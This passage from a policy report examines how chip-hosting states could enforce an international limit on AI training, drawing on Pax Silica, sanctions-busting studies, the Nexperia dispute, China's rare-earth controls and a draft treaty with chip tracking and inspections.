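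On 15 November 2026, ten members went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration, whose text Tulsa Today reproduced. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They agreed on a broad definition of sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a significant advantage. They also defined critical infrastructure broadly, to include the ports, power supplies and networks on which AI supply chains depend.

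The declaration does not yet oblige any government to register chips, refuse customers or admit inspectors. The closest it comes to an obligation is the signatories' resolution to set up working groups, which has no deadline. The State Department proposed five groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure supply-chain hubs, and security. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes the result as a binding-sounding "framework" to prevent technology leaks, and quotes an Israeli official who calls it a move to practical steps.

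| Text | Who signed | What they must do | What they only declare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first; 24 or 25 by September 2026 | Nothing specific | An intention to cooperate on investment, supply chains and security |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 countries and regions | Nothing specific | Support for policies that favour growth over strict regulation |
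| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 members of Pax Silica | Set up working groups, with no deadline | That protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure is a shared task |

These texts are meant to secure supplies and keep the United States and its partners ahead. None of them limits AI development. Helberg told reporters in December 2025 that his strategy was to create "a competitive edge so steep, so insurmountable" that no rival could match it, according to Mother Jones. He also described American policy as doing "whatever it takes to win the AI race". A training run that broke a treaty limit would not concern the coalition if an American company carried it out with legally purchased chips.

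The AI Opportunity Statement may make an agreement harder to reach. It is not binding and seems to be mainly about domestic regulation, so a signatory could later support a training limit without violating it. But 35 governments have told Washington that they prefer growth to strict rules, and many of them did so partly to improve their access to American technology. An agreement would have to offer them something in return for taking the opposite position.

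The coalition could still be useful to an agreement. Its members already meet, and a working group on supply chains could agree on a common format for chip records if they wanted one. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* questions whether the coalition has changed much so far. It describes the original declaration as mainly a signal, because the United States was already using export controls, subsidies and mining agreements to reorganise the chip industry.

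### The draft letter and China's rival organisation

China offered host states an alternative on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair through international cooperation. Unlike Pax Silica, it is a formal intergovernmental body with its own headquarters. The Xinhua article does not mention any limit on training.

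Kazakhstan signed with China three weeks after joining Pax Silica, becoming the only country known to belong to both groups. Its government hoped that joining Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The United States wanted Kazakhstan's minerals.

American officials responded by drafting a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, an August Reuters report carried by the Indian Express, describes the draft. In it, the State Department warns signatories that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and tells them: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." An American official told Reuters the point was that "you can't have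 it both ways".

Reuters could not find out when the State Department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. The department would not comment. The draft is therefore good evidence of what some officials wanted in August, but weak evidence of American policy.

The letter also asks for more than the members agreed to. The State Department calls signing the declaration "a commitment", but the declaration contains little that a member could break. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, thinks the letter is an attempt to close this gap.

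The inequality explains Kazakhstan's hedge. Its membership of both groups is public, so *p* is 1, and its choice depends on whether it expects the United States to expel it. Expulsion would lose the United States a mineral supplier just as it is trying to rely less on China. If Kazakhstan expects Washington to tolerate the arrangement, it can collect benefits from both sides. The letter would make the threat of expulsion more credible only if Washington was prepared to carry it out.

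Many host states hedge by selling to both sides without joining any group. The Dutch company ASML, for example, still sells its less advanced machines to China, and a letter about membership would not change that.

China objects to the whole approach. VOA reported that, after the San Francisco Declaration, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should benefit all humanity and China opposed closed, exclusive groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' own companies of customers.

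China's complaint about exclusion seems mostly fair. The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country, but the draft letter makes this hard to accept. However, China does not reliably keep supply chains open either, so a host that chose it for reliability could be disappointed. China restricted exports of critical minerals during its tariff dispute with the United States, and Reuters reports that it is considering limits on foreign access to some of its best AI models.

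The objection is a serious problem for an AI development agreement, because China would not trust monitoring by a coalition whose leader wants to defeat it in an AI race. An agreement between the two powers would need host states that could work with both, and the draft letter would punish them for joining a Chinese-led body. Kazakhstan could contribute little, since it isn't a major host of chips or data centres. Singapore or the UAE would be more useful, but both have signed the San Francisco Declaration and have more to lose by annoying Washington.

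### Specialising in an input that others need

Advisers to these middle powers, countries with useful technology or resources but no chance of matching the United States or China, disagree about what they should do. One suggestion is to control something others cannot easily replace. Leicht, who writes on AI strategy, urges them to use their positions at bottlenecks aggressively and to negotiate together. A specialised host faces a smaller credible *L* in the inequality, because anyone who punishes it risks losing its product.

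The Netherlands is the best test of how far a host state can hedge. According to the Atlantic Council, the United States repeatedly asked it to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, and in spring 2026 it was still taking part without signing. Startmag lists it among the signatories in June, so it may have given in by then, but it was not one of the ten that signed in San Francisco. ASML's monopoly evidently let the Dutch government hold off signing for some time without any obvious penalty, but it has not stopped Congress from moving towards the MATCH Act.

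Taiwan did worse, although it makes most of the world's advanced chips. It joined the launch only as a "guest contributor", along with the EU, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), probably because of its disputed status. Chen, Wu and Gorin report in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* that American officials, when asked why, said more members might join soon. Taiwan later endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement. A host can make a product too important to ignore and still not become a full member, and the same could happen to Taiwan in an agreement that includes China.

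Leverage of this kind also weakens with use, so Stanford FSI calls it a possible "depreciating asset". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their chip industries as instruments of pressure at all, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. This directly contradicts Leicht. Brookings seems right about ordinary trade disputes. Enforcing an AI agreement is different, because a violator would have little to fear from a host that had publicly ruled out withholding its products.

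### Trading alignment for access

Leicht mainly advises countries to import the best AI instead of building it. He thinks only the United States and China have the money, energy, chips and talent to compete at the frontier. He proposes "compute for access" deals, in which governments would back large computing projects with American developers. In return, the developers would guarantee AI services to the government and set terms for private companies. He has also co-written a report on how the United States could promote such exports.

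He distinguishes three dangers for the buyer, each with its own remedy:

- The developer raises prices or offers worse service. The buyer should make sure that it can switch to a competitor.
- The developer diverts scarce computing capacity to other uses. The buyer should spread its contracts over several companies and countries, because it cannot stockpile AI services.
- The exporting country cuts off access altogether. The buyer should run its most sensitive work on its own secure systems and keep a weaker model from an ally in reserve.

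Leicht considers the third danger, a cut-off, remote because it would ruin the exporter's reputation. Something close to a cut-off happened in June 2026, when, Brookings reports, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody until the government lifted the order. Stanford FSI found that foreign governments paid more attention to Washington's ability to switch the models off than to the models' dangers.

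Hosts that aligned with the United States have had mixed results. The UAE got easier licensing and, after a year's wait, its first chips. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the Commerce Department put it on the list of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Israel was also a founding signatory, but its chip designers could not qualify as authorised.

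American export officials seem to have judged hosts by what happened to chips on their territory, and signing declarations did not protect the hosts. This is sensible enforcement, but it makes the coalition's promise of access worth less to them. A host that can sign everything Washington asks it to and still need a licence for every shipment will expect *S* to be unreliable and ask for more of it in advance.

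A country that has no frontier developer and buys its AI from abroad could find a training limit easier to accept. It has no domestic company to protect, and it could keep using existing models because a limit on training does not stop anyone from running them. It would also find it hard to defy its supplier. For example, a host whose hospitals and tax office relied on American models could hardly cut the power to an American company's data centre.

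### Pooling resources to keep a choice

Brookings recommends that middle powers share data centres, some large training runs, testing and energy investment, which none of them can afford alone, while each keeps control over how it uses AI. It calls this "modular sovereignty". The group would keep buying American processors and using Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no single supplier could stop its most important work.

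Japan has begun trying to depend less on the United States through Noetra, a consortium that is developing AI for robots and factories with investment from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Rubin chips from Nvidia, an American company. Brookings acknowledges that this leaves the project exposed to American export controls.

Europe's record is weaker. France at first opposed joining Pax Silica, and the EU signed more than six months after Japan and South Korea. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects that year. European governments also compete to host the centres, which is a bad sign for a plan that requires them to share computing capacity with Tokyo and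 Seoul.

The United States could also divide the group. Brookings expects Washington to respond with chip licences, conditions on cloud contracts or pressure on its military allies. It also notes that the draft letter does not name China and refers only to "duplicative" initiatives. Washington could apply that word to a purely Japanese-European project, or to an agreement among chip hosts to set conditions on exports. Stanford FSI thinks the United States might offer members separate deals to prevent an alternative from forming. The last country to stay in the group could then demand very favourable terms for leaving, for much the same reason that the last evader can charge more.

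Brookings suggests that the group build up reserves of advanced chips to withstand such pressure. The reserves would protect hospitals and power grids from a sudden American cut-off, but they would also lower *L* for every member and give monitors of an AI development agreement another large stock of chips to watch.

Shared training runs would complicate matters further. On the assumptions used earlier, Noetra's cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest of the proposed limits, in about a day, even if a Rubin chip were no faster than an H100. Japan would then be a third country with its own developer to protect, so it would have reason to press for a limit high enough for that developer to continue.

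## How sanctions through host states work and where they leak

Suppose monitors discover that a company has trained a model above the agreed limit, with its government's approval. The other members of the agreement could have host states withhold something that the violator needs. This would take five steps:

1. The monitors present their evidence, and the members decide whether it proves a violation. The accused government will dispute it, which could take weeks or months.
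2. The members agree on what to withhold and which hosts have to act.
3. Each host gives the decision legal force, for example by revoking export licences or ordering a cloud company to drop a customer.
4. Companies stop deliveries, withdraw engineers or close accounts.
5. The violator uses up its stocks and looks for other suppliers. It may also retaliate against the hosts.

A violator with a million H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest of the proposed limits, in about a month, probably before any host issued an order. Sanctions are therefore more useful for deterring a run, or for limiting what the violator can do next, than for interrupting one.

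The delay after a host's order depends on what the host withholds.

| What hosts withhold | Who gives the order | When the violator feels it | What the violator keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented computing | The data centre's host, or the operator's home state | Minutes to days | Its own chips |
| Payments | States whose banks or currency its suppliers need | Weeks | Its chips, and suppliers that accept other payment |
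| New AI chips | Taiwan, South Korea and states that export servers | Days if customs officers stop finished chips, months if factories only refuse new orders | Every chip it has |
| Servicing and parts for chipmaking machines | The Netherlands and Japan | A year or more | Its chips, and factories that slowly decline |
| New chipmaking machines | The Netherlands and Japan | Possibly years, if it has stockpiled | Its chips and existing factories |

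Cutting off rented computing is the only measure here that directly takes away capacity the violator already uses. Bans on selling and servicing chipmaking machines matter only against a country with its own chip factories.

### Direct denial and secondary sanctions

In direct denial, a host refuses to supply the violator. A secondary sanction punishes a company or bank in another country for dealing with the violator. The American foreign direct product rule applies to goods made abroad, but it is still direct denial because it covers only goods that depend on American technology, a link that secondary sanctions don't require.

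In December 2023, President Biden threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions if they helped Russia's military industry. Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024) explains that the order targets conduct entirely outside the United States, including indirect help such as services to a customer who trades with Russia. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* cites reports that banks in Turkey, China, the UAE and Central Asia then delayed or refused payments. The payments blog Moneyness (2024) cites a Reuters figure that Turkish exports to Russia were 39% lower in January 2024 than a year earlier. The timing is consistent with an effect from the order, but one month of trade data is weak evidence.

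European companies reacted the same way over Iran. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, the EU stayed in and wanted to keep trading with Iran. KSE (2025), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics, reports that European companies left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to dollars. In 2019 the EU set up an alternative payment system called INSTEX, which failed.

Parties to an AI development agreement could make the same kind of threat against a cloud company that rents chips to a violator, or a bank that finances its purchases. But few governments can make such a threat. If the United States broke the agreement, no other country could threaten the world's banks with the loss of dollars. Cleary Gottlieb notes that secondary sanctions involve a lot of discretion and political calculation, so hosts would have to guess whether Washington meant to impose them.

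Secondary sanctions can also divide the countries that impose them from their allies. American sanctions on the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil, which took effect in November 2025, threatened the companies' business partners worldwide. FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* describes the dilemma this created for the EU, which wanted to put pressure on Russia without splitting its own members.

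### Why denial leaves the existing chips in use

A violator that had 1 million H100-equivalents and planned to add another million every year would have 3 million after two years if nobody interfered. If hosts stopped 80% of the new chips, 200,000 a year would still get through, and the violator would have 1.4 million after two years. In general, a violator that starts with *S* chips and plans to add *a* a year has *S* + (1 − *e*)*at* after *t* years, where *e* is the share of new chips that hosts stop.

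In this example, denial cuts growth by 80% but cuts the computing available over the two years by only 40%, from 4 million chip-years to 2.4 million, because the original million chips keep running. Those chips can perform 10²⁷ FLOP every month, so denial alone cannot stop a violation of that size.

Denial is more effective against a project that needs more chips than the violator already has. Suppose the project needs 2 million chips, which the violator would normally have in a year. With 80% denial the wait is five years, and with 90% it is ten. The first 80% of denial therefore adds four years and the next 10% adds five more, so the last leaks are worth closing even at considerable expense.

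Chips also wear out, but this reduces the violator's stock slowly, and only if more chips fail than arrive. Suppose a fifth of its chips fail every year. If hosts stop all new supplies, the violator still has about half of its original million after three years. If 200,000 new chips a year get through, the stock stays at a million.

Sanctions have more effect when the violator rents some of its chips abroad. If it rents 400,000 of its million H100s and the host states cut them off, it drops to 600,000 at once. If sanctions also blocked 80% of its new chip supply, it would need two years to return to a million, ignoring chip failures. Even so, the remaining 600,000 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in seven weeks.

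A government that plans a violation can also choose when to start. If it buys chips legally for one more year, it will have 2 million before anyone withholds anything. The other members therefore need to watch how many chips each country accumulates while it is still complying.

### Who busts sanctions

The 80% figure is invented, and real sanctions often leak badly. *Busted Sanctions*, by the political scientist Early, examined 96 American sanctions efforts from 1950 to 2002. About two-thirds failed to achieve their aims, and the failed efforts lasted almost nine years on average. Previous studies had mostly recorded whether the target received any outside help, while Early measured how much trade and aid each target received and how this changed over time.

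He distinguishes two kinds of sanctions buster. Trade-based busters let their companies profit from selling to the target. Aid-based busters give the target money or goods for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. Aid is costly, so fewer countries provide it. Both kinds made American sanctions much less likely to succeed, and even one large trade-based buster had a substantial effect.

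The United Arab Emirates is his main example of trade-based sanctions-busting. Dubai supplied Iran with American goods for decades, and the trade grew faster after the UAE formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. In 2012, a few months after Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, Iran bought gold with its earnings from gas sales to Turkey. Turkey's gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Couriers carried much of it in their hand luggage, since UAE rules let each visitor bring in 50 kilograms. The gold could then go from Dubai to Iran.

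Early found that countries that bust sanctions through trade tend to have large, open economies, to be close to the sanctioned country and to do business there already. American allies were also more likely than other countries to bust sanctions, and he thinks their governments expected the alliance to protect them from punishment. A later reanalysis of data for 1950–2006 with a different statistical model changed some of the field's central findings, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on the details of this profile.

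Still, the profile suggests that the easiest route around chip controls runs through a friendly trading hub such as Singapore or Dubai, which monitors may miss if they concentrate on countries hostile to the agreement. The UAE's case also suggests that pressure on a hub can work, though slowly. According to Early, changes in American policy between 2006 and 2013 began to curb the UAE's trade on Iran's behalf, about three decades after the first sanctions.

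He measures success by whether the target gave in to American demands. That measure only partly fits the agreement, because hosts can keep chips from a violator even if the violator concedes nothing.

### How Russia replaced what it could no longer buy

More recent evidence comes from the export bans Western governments imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, used customs data for 2019–2024 to compare sanctioned goods with other goods and Russia with other destinations. The embargo reduced the EU's direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia by about 73%, and those of high-priority items, such as microelectronics used in weapons, by 93%.

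Russia then bought more from China, India, Turkey and the countries around the Caspian Sea. To find out whether they were reselling European goods or supplying goods from elsewhere, Ito checked whether each country's exports of a product to Russia rose and fell with its imports of the same product from the EU. A 1% rise in imports from the EU usually went with a rise of only 0.02–0.03% in exports to Russia. He concludes that new suppliers mattered much more than re-exports, though he concedes that customs categories cannot fully separate the two.

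The EU's sales of these goods to Russia fell by about $20 billion in 2022, and Russia-friendly countries made up for about half of the drop. Ito reports that they offset almost all of the EU's reduction in 2023. His figures are year-on-year changes, so this probably does not mean that Russia had recovered everything it lost in 2022. Makarin and Nigmatulina (2025) found in Russian customs data that imports from the sanctioning countries fell by 55%, while total imports of the sanctioned products fell by 27% through 2023.

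Smugglers also adapted quickly, finding new routes within two to four months, according to *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024). In one method, an exporter declared goods for Kazakhstan, Armenia or the Kyrgyz Republic and sent them through Russia, but the goods never arrived. About half of the unusual extra exports to these three countries disappeared this way. In February 2023 the EU restricted the transit through Russia of goods with military uses, and losses of these goods then declined somewhat.

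Extra exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries made up for only about 10% of the lost direct exports. Chupilkin and colleagues also found less rerouting of products that traders usually buy with bank finance, which suggests that banks can help to enforce a ban. But a watchdog found that some flows of high-priority goods to Russia through Central Asia increased in 2025, according to Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026). Kazakhstan, one of the countries involved, has since joined Pax Silica.

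Politics and business ties both affect whether companies in third countries comply with sanctions. Scheckenhofer (2025) found that the likelihood of exporting military goods to Russia rose by 20 percentage points more in Russia-friendly countries than in neutral ones. Within neutral countries, companies that sold more to the sanctioning states complied more, according to *To Comply or Not to Comply*. Similarly, a cloud company with many American customers would have more to lose from serving a violator than a local operator with only one large client would.

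### What would be different for chips

The main leak in the Russian case was new suppliers, because many countries make machine tools and ordinary electronics that could replace European goods. A violator of an AI agreement would find it much harder to replace advanced AI chips, since few other suppliers would be available. China is the exception because it makes its own chips and could sell some to others if it stayed outside the agreement.

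If a violator's project needed another million chips and lost only 27% of its planned supply, as Russia did with sanctioned imports, it would be delayed by about four months. If smuggling were the only leak and restored 10% of the supply, the delay would be nine years. Neither delay is a forecast, because Chupilkin and colleagues' 10% figure covers only three countries, and chips may be easier or harder to smuggle than other sanctioned goods.

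Chips have serial numbers, which could make losses in transit easier to catch. An exporter could hold back the next shipment until officials in the destination country confirm that the last one arrived. This would help only if those officials were honest and physically checked the chips. Chupilkin and colleagues found that false product descriptions played a small part overall in trade with Russia, but the servers seized in Kuala Lumpur, which were described as "computer components", suggest that false descriptions could matter more for chips.

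Smugglers have an advantage in timing, because a route that took two to four months to set up could be ready at about the time TSMC delivered the violator's last chips.

Russia needed a steady supply of parts for a long war, so a small leak did it limited good. Under an AI agreement, however, one truckload of servers could be enough to exceed the strictest proposed training limit.

Customs records would also miss rented chips. Ito found the rerouted goods in these records, as did Chupilkin and colleagues, but if a shell company rented chips in Thailand for a violator, the records would show only an ordinary Thai import.

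### China's response to the Dutch seizure of Nexperia

A host also has to expect retaliation. The Netherlands faced this in 2025 over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and household electronics and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. The United States had put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials warned the Dutch of further measures unless Nexperia replaced its Chinese chief executive.

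On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing security of supply. An Amsterdam court also removed Wingtech's control. On 4 October, China stopped exports of Nexperia's finished chips. Carmakers soon ran short of them, and Nissan cut production at two factories.

China relaxed the export ban in early November, and the Dutch government then suspended its intervention as a gesture of goodwill. The court's order stayed in place, so Wingtech did not get its company back (Jacobs, *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*). By May 2026, Nexperia had in effect split into a Chinese part and an international part, and both were losing money, according to IO+'s *Nexperia parent company risks (reputational) damage* (2026).

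The dispute has since escalated, and Nexperia has sued its owner, Wingtech, for $2 billion in damages in the Netherlands (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). In mid-November the Amsterdam court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, whose shares had lost more than 70% of their value since January (Yicai Global, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*, 2026). Court-appointed officials plan to seek investors to buy a stake in Nexperia (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

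Although the Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's headquarters, the company finished its chips in factories under China's authority. ASML's monopoly did not protect European carmakers from a shortage of cheap chips. A violator can retaliate wherever the host is weak, including by withholding goods unrelated to AI.

China imposed its export ban within four days, and the ban caused shortages within weeks. A Dutch ban on servicing Chinese chipmaking machines might take a year to reduce Chinese output. During that year the host would suffer more than the violator, and its voters and companies would ask what the sanction had achieved.

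### China's rare-earth controls

China has a stronger means of retaliation in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chip production. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. On 9 October it announced much wider controls. Under one of them, a company outside China would need Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* adds that products made with Chinese rare-earth processing technology would also need permission.

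China's licence requirement resembles the American foreign direct product rule. A South Korean company could have needed an American licence for a product's technology and a Chinese licence for its metal. If one government had ordered the company to supply a customer and the other had forbidden the sale, the company would have had to disobey one of them.

China suspended the October controls on 7 November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. In return, the United States reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Many observers saw that ban as retaliation for American restrictions on chip exports.

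| Chinese measure | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | In force |
| Wider controls, including the 0.1% rule, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, though ordinary licensing continues |

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported the first extension on 9 November. China announced the second on 24 November, eight days after the new American rule on remote access to chips. A UBS analyst quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) wrote that Beijing had threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead with that rule. China evidently decided not to use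 these minerals as a countermeasure for now, perhaps because the two governments were still negotiating trade.

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), stresses that China has suspended some restrictions without dismantling its system of controls. China could bring the restrictions back quickly.

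The 2025 exchange is a bad precedent for an AI development agreement. Washington postponed an export control to get Chinese minerals, which was a reasonable trade in a tariff dispute. But if penalties for forbidden training could be bargained over in the same way, a violator with plenty of minerals could trade them for relief. Host states would then be reluctant to offend a violator that Washington might soon forgive.

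### Why repeated use encourages substitution

A company or country that fears a cut-off must decide whether to buy a substitute. Suppose each cut-off costs it *C*, it expects one with probability *q* in any year, and a substitute costs *K* and protects it for *N* years. Ignoring interest, the substitute is worth buying if *qCN* > *K*.

If *C* is $10 billion, *K* is $20 billion and *N* is ten years, the substitute pays for itself once *q* exceeds 20%. A customer that puts the risk at 5% will not build it. After one cut-off, the customer may raise its estimate to 30%, and then it should build. Each use of a chokepoint raises *q*, including for customers that were not the target.

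Nexperia seems to have reasoned this way. After China stopped Nexperia's exports, the company reportedly planned to do 90% of its production outside China by mid-2026 and to spend $300 million expanding a site in Malaysia. These figures appeared during its dispute with Wingtech, so they deserve some caution, but IO+ confirmed in May that production was moving to other countries.

Short suspensions can have much the same effect. Tom's Hardware pointed out in 2025 that the pause in China's rare-earth controls gave companies time to stockpile and look for other sources. China has since extended the pause by only two months, which keeps buyers worried about a cut-off. This gives China some bargaining power, but it also gives its customers a reason and an opportunity to switch suppliers.

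Some chokepoints survive even when their users badly want an alternative. Several European governments backed INSTEX, but it failed because banks and companies needed the dollar for the rest of their business. ASML's machines are probably closer to the dollar in this respect than Nexperia's chips are.

An agreement could slow substitution by letting hosts cut off supplies only after the members formally find a violation, because compliant customers would have less to fear. A host that also used its position in trade disputes, or in a quarrel like the one between Taiwan and South Africa, would undo much of this reassurance. A government secretly planning a violation would still build up stocks and look for substitutes.

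### Sharing the cost of enforcement

A host that loses sales and then suffers retaliation bears costs for a result that benefits every member. Burden-sharing would spread these costs. Suppose a host loses $5 billion a year in profits and another $3 billion to retaliation, and the members divide the $8 billion in proportion to the size of their economies. A host with 2% of their combined output would pay $160 million, and the others would pay $7.84 billion. Burden-sharing therefore raises *S* in the compliance inequality when the host most needs it.

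Morgan and Xia (2026), in *Bystander on the Fence*, model a sanctions dispute with three players: a coalition that imposes sanctions, a target, and a large bystander that both sides want to win over. They apply the model to Russian oil, treating India and China together as the bystander. The observed trade best matches a version in which the bystander cooperates with Russia. They estimate that sanctions could have been about 70% more effective if India and China had acted independently or the coalition had made them a better offer.

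Payments also affect how evenly the partners share the work. In one of the paper's examples, the coalition and the bystander together want to reduce Russia's gains from the oil trade by a set amount. If the coalition can hardly compensate the bystander, it has to charge a tariff of about 150% on Russian oil while the bystander charges 20%. If its payments reach the bystander in full, both charge about 40%. A host might similarly accept a much larger share of enforcement if others reliably covered its losses.

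They also find that the coalition can sometimes benefit from losing the contest for the bystander, because its bid forces the target to offer more. This suits a sanction meant to drain Russia's money, but it applies poorly to an AI agreement, because a violator that pays a host twice the normal price for chips can still train its model.

Compensation has some precedent. Article 50 of the United Nations Charter lets a state consult the Security Council if carrying out sanctions causes it special economic problems, but gives it no right to money. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Western and Gulf governments gave billions of dollars to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, which the crisis and the embargo had hit hard. The donors were paying for a coalition in a war that was already under way. Governments might be slower to pay the Netherlands for sales lost to sanctions over a training run that had not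 yet harmed anyone.

The members should put money into a fund before any violation occurs, because otherwise each will hope that the others pay, and the host will know this when it decides whether to act. The fund would also need rules for estimating losses, since ASML would have an incentive to overstate how many machines it would have sold.

Compensation would not be enough to protect a host from some kinds of retaliation. When Nexperia's chip deliveries stopped, money could not have kept Nissan's production lines running. Members could hold shared stocks of cheap chips and critical minerals and promise to release them to any host that suffers retaliation. A six-month supply would run out before a ban on servicing took effect, which needs a year or more, but it would give the host's companies time to find other suppliers before its government came under pressure to give in.

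## Agreement designs and the role each gives to host states

A compensation fund and shared stocks would need members that had promised in advance to pay and act. Published designs for an AI development agreement differ on who should promise first: the United States and China, a group of middle powers acting without them, or the states that supply AI chips.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

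Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, host states would have many duties but, at least at first, no vote on the executive council, which decides by consensus and initially includes only the United States and China. The council can invite other parties to its debates, but it can amend the agreement without their approval. A host that joined would therefore accept in advance any duty that the United States and China later agreed to add.

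Every party would have 120 days to bring its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites, and would then update its register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so a Dutch university could not start one in Amsterdam without China's consent.

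In chipmaking states, monitors would track each AI chip from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly to a declared site. If they could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap total annual production. Parties could normally buy AI chips from one another, but they would need the council's unanimous approval to transfer equipment for making the chips. ASML, for example, would need China's consent to equip a TSMC factory in Arizona and American consent to equip an SMIC factory in Shanghai.

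Outsiders would normally get neither AI chips nor the equipment. The draft also controls exports to them of all chips made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, including chips for phones and cars. For a country with no AI industry, this wider control is probably a stronger reason to join than anything in the draft about AI. Outsiders could still rent computing in the members' monitored data centres, though the drafters suggest banning that too if necessary.

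MIRI, the institute where the drafters work, also proposes incentives. Members would get access to the coalition's computing power for approved uses, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. MIRI considers Taiwan, the Netherlands and countries with very large numbers of chips to be essential members.

Taiwan could take part in an agreement without signing it. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. This looks like the most practical way to avoid the dispute over Taiwan's status, but the details would be difficult. For example, a party can reject the inspectors chosen for a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice). As a non-party, Taiwan would need a separate right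 to keep Chinese inspectors out of TSMC's factories.

Leaving would also hurt some hosts far more than others. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Malaysia would lose data centres, while South Korea would lose much of its largest export industry. A sole supplier has the most leverage before it joins, so it should negotiate its terms then.

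### Whether the superpowers need the hosts' consent

If the United States and China agreed on all this, they could perhaps force the hosts to comply. No host could play one against the other, and few could afford to lose both markets. Giving hosts votes would then only add governments that could obstruct the agreement. Scher and colleagues make the related point that an agreement can respond faster if fewer parties have to approve changes.

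The argument is convincing where the superpowers want a host to refuse a customer, but weaker where they want it to keep good records, because a reluctant government can comply slowly and check very little. The Netherlands has resisted American pressure over servicing for years, although joint pressure from Washington and Beijing would be much harder to resist.

Coercion also does nothing about violations by the superpowers themselves. A challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The same rule would let either veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each could still use its own intelligence services to monitor the other, and the draft lets a party take "protective actions" without the council's prior approval. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, and are a last resort after measures such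 as sanctions. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would be a much worse way to enforce the agreement than having the Netherlands withhold spare parts.

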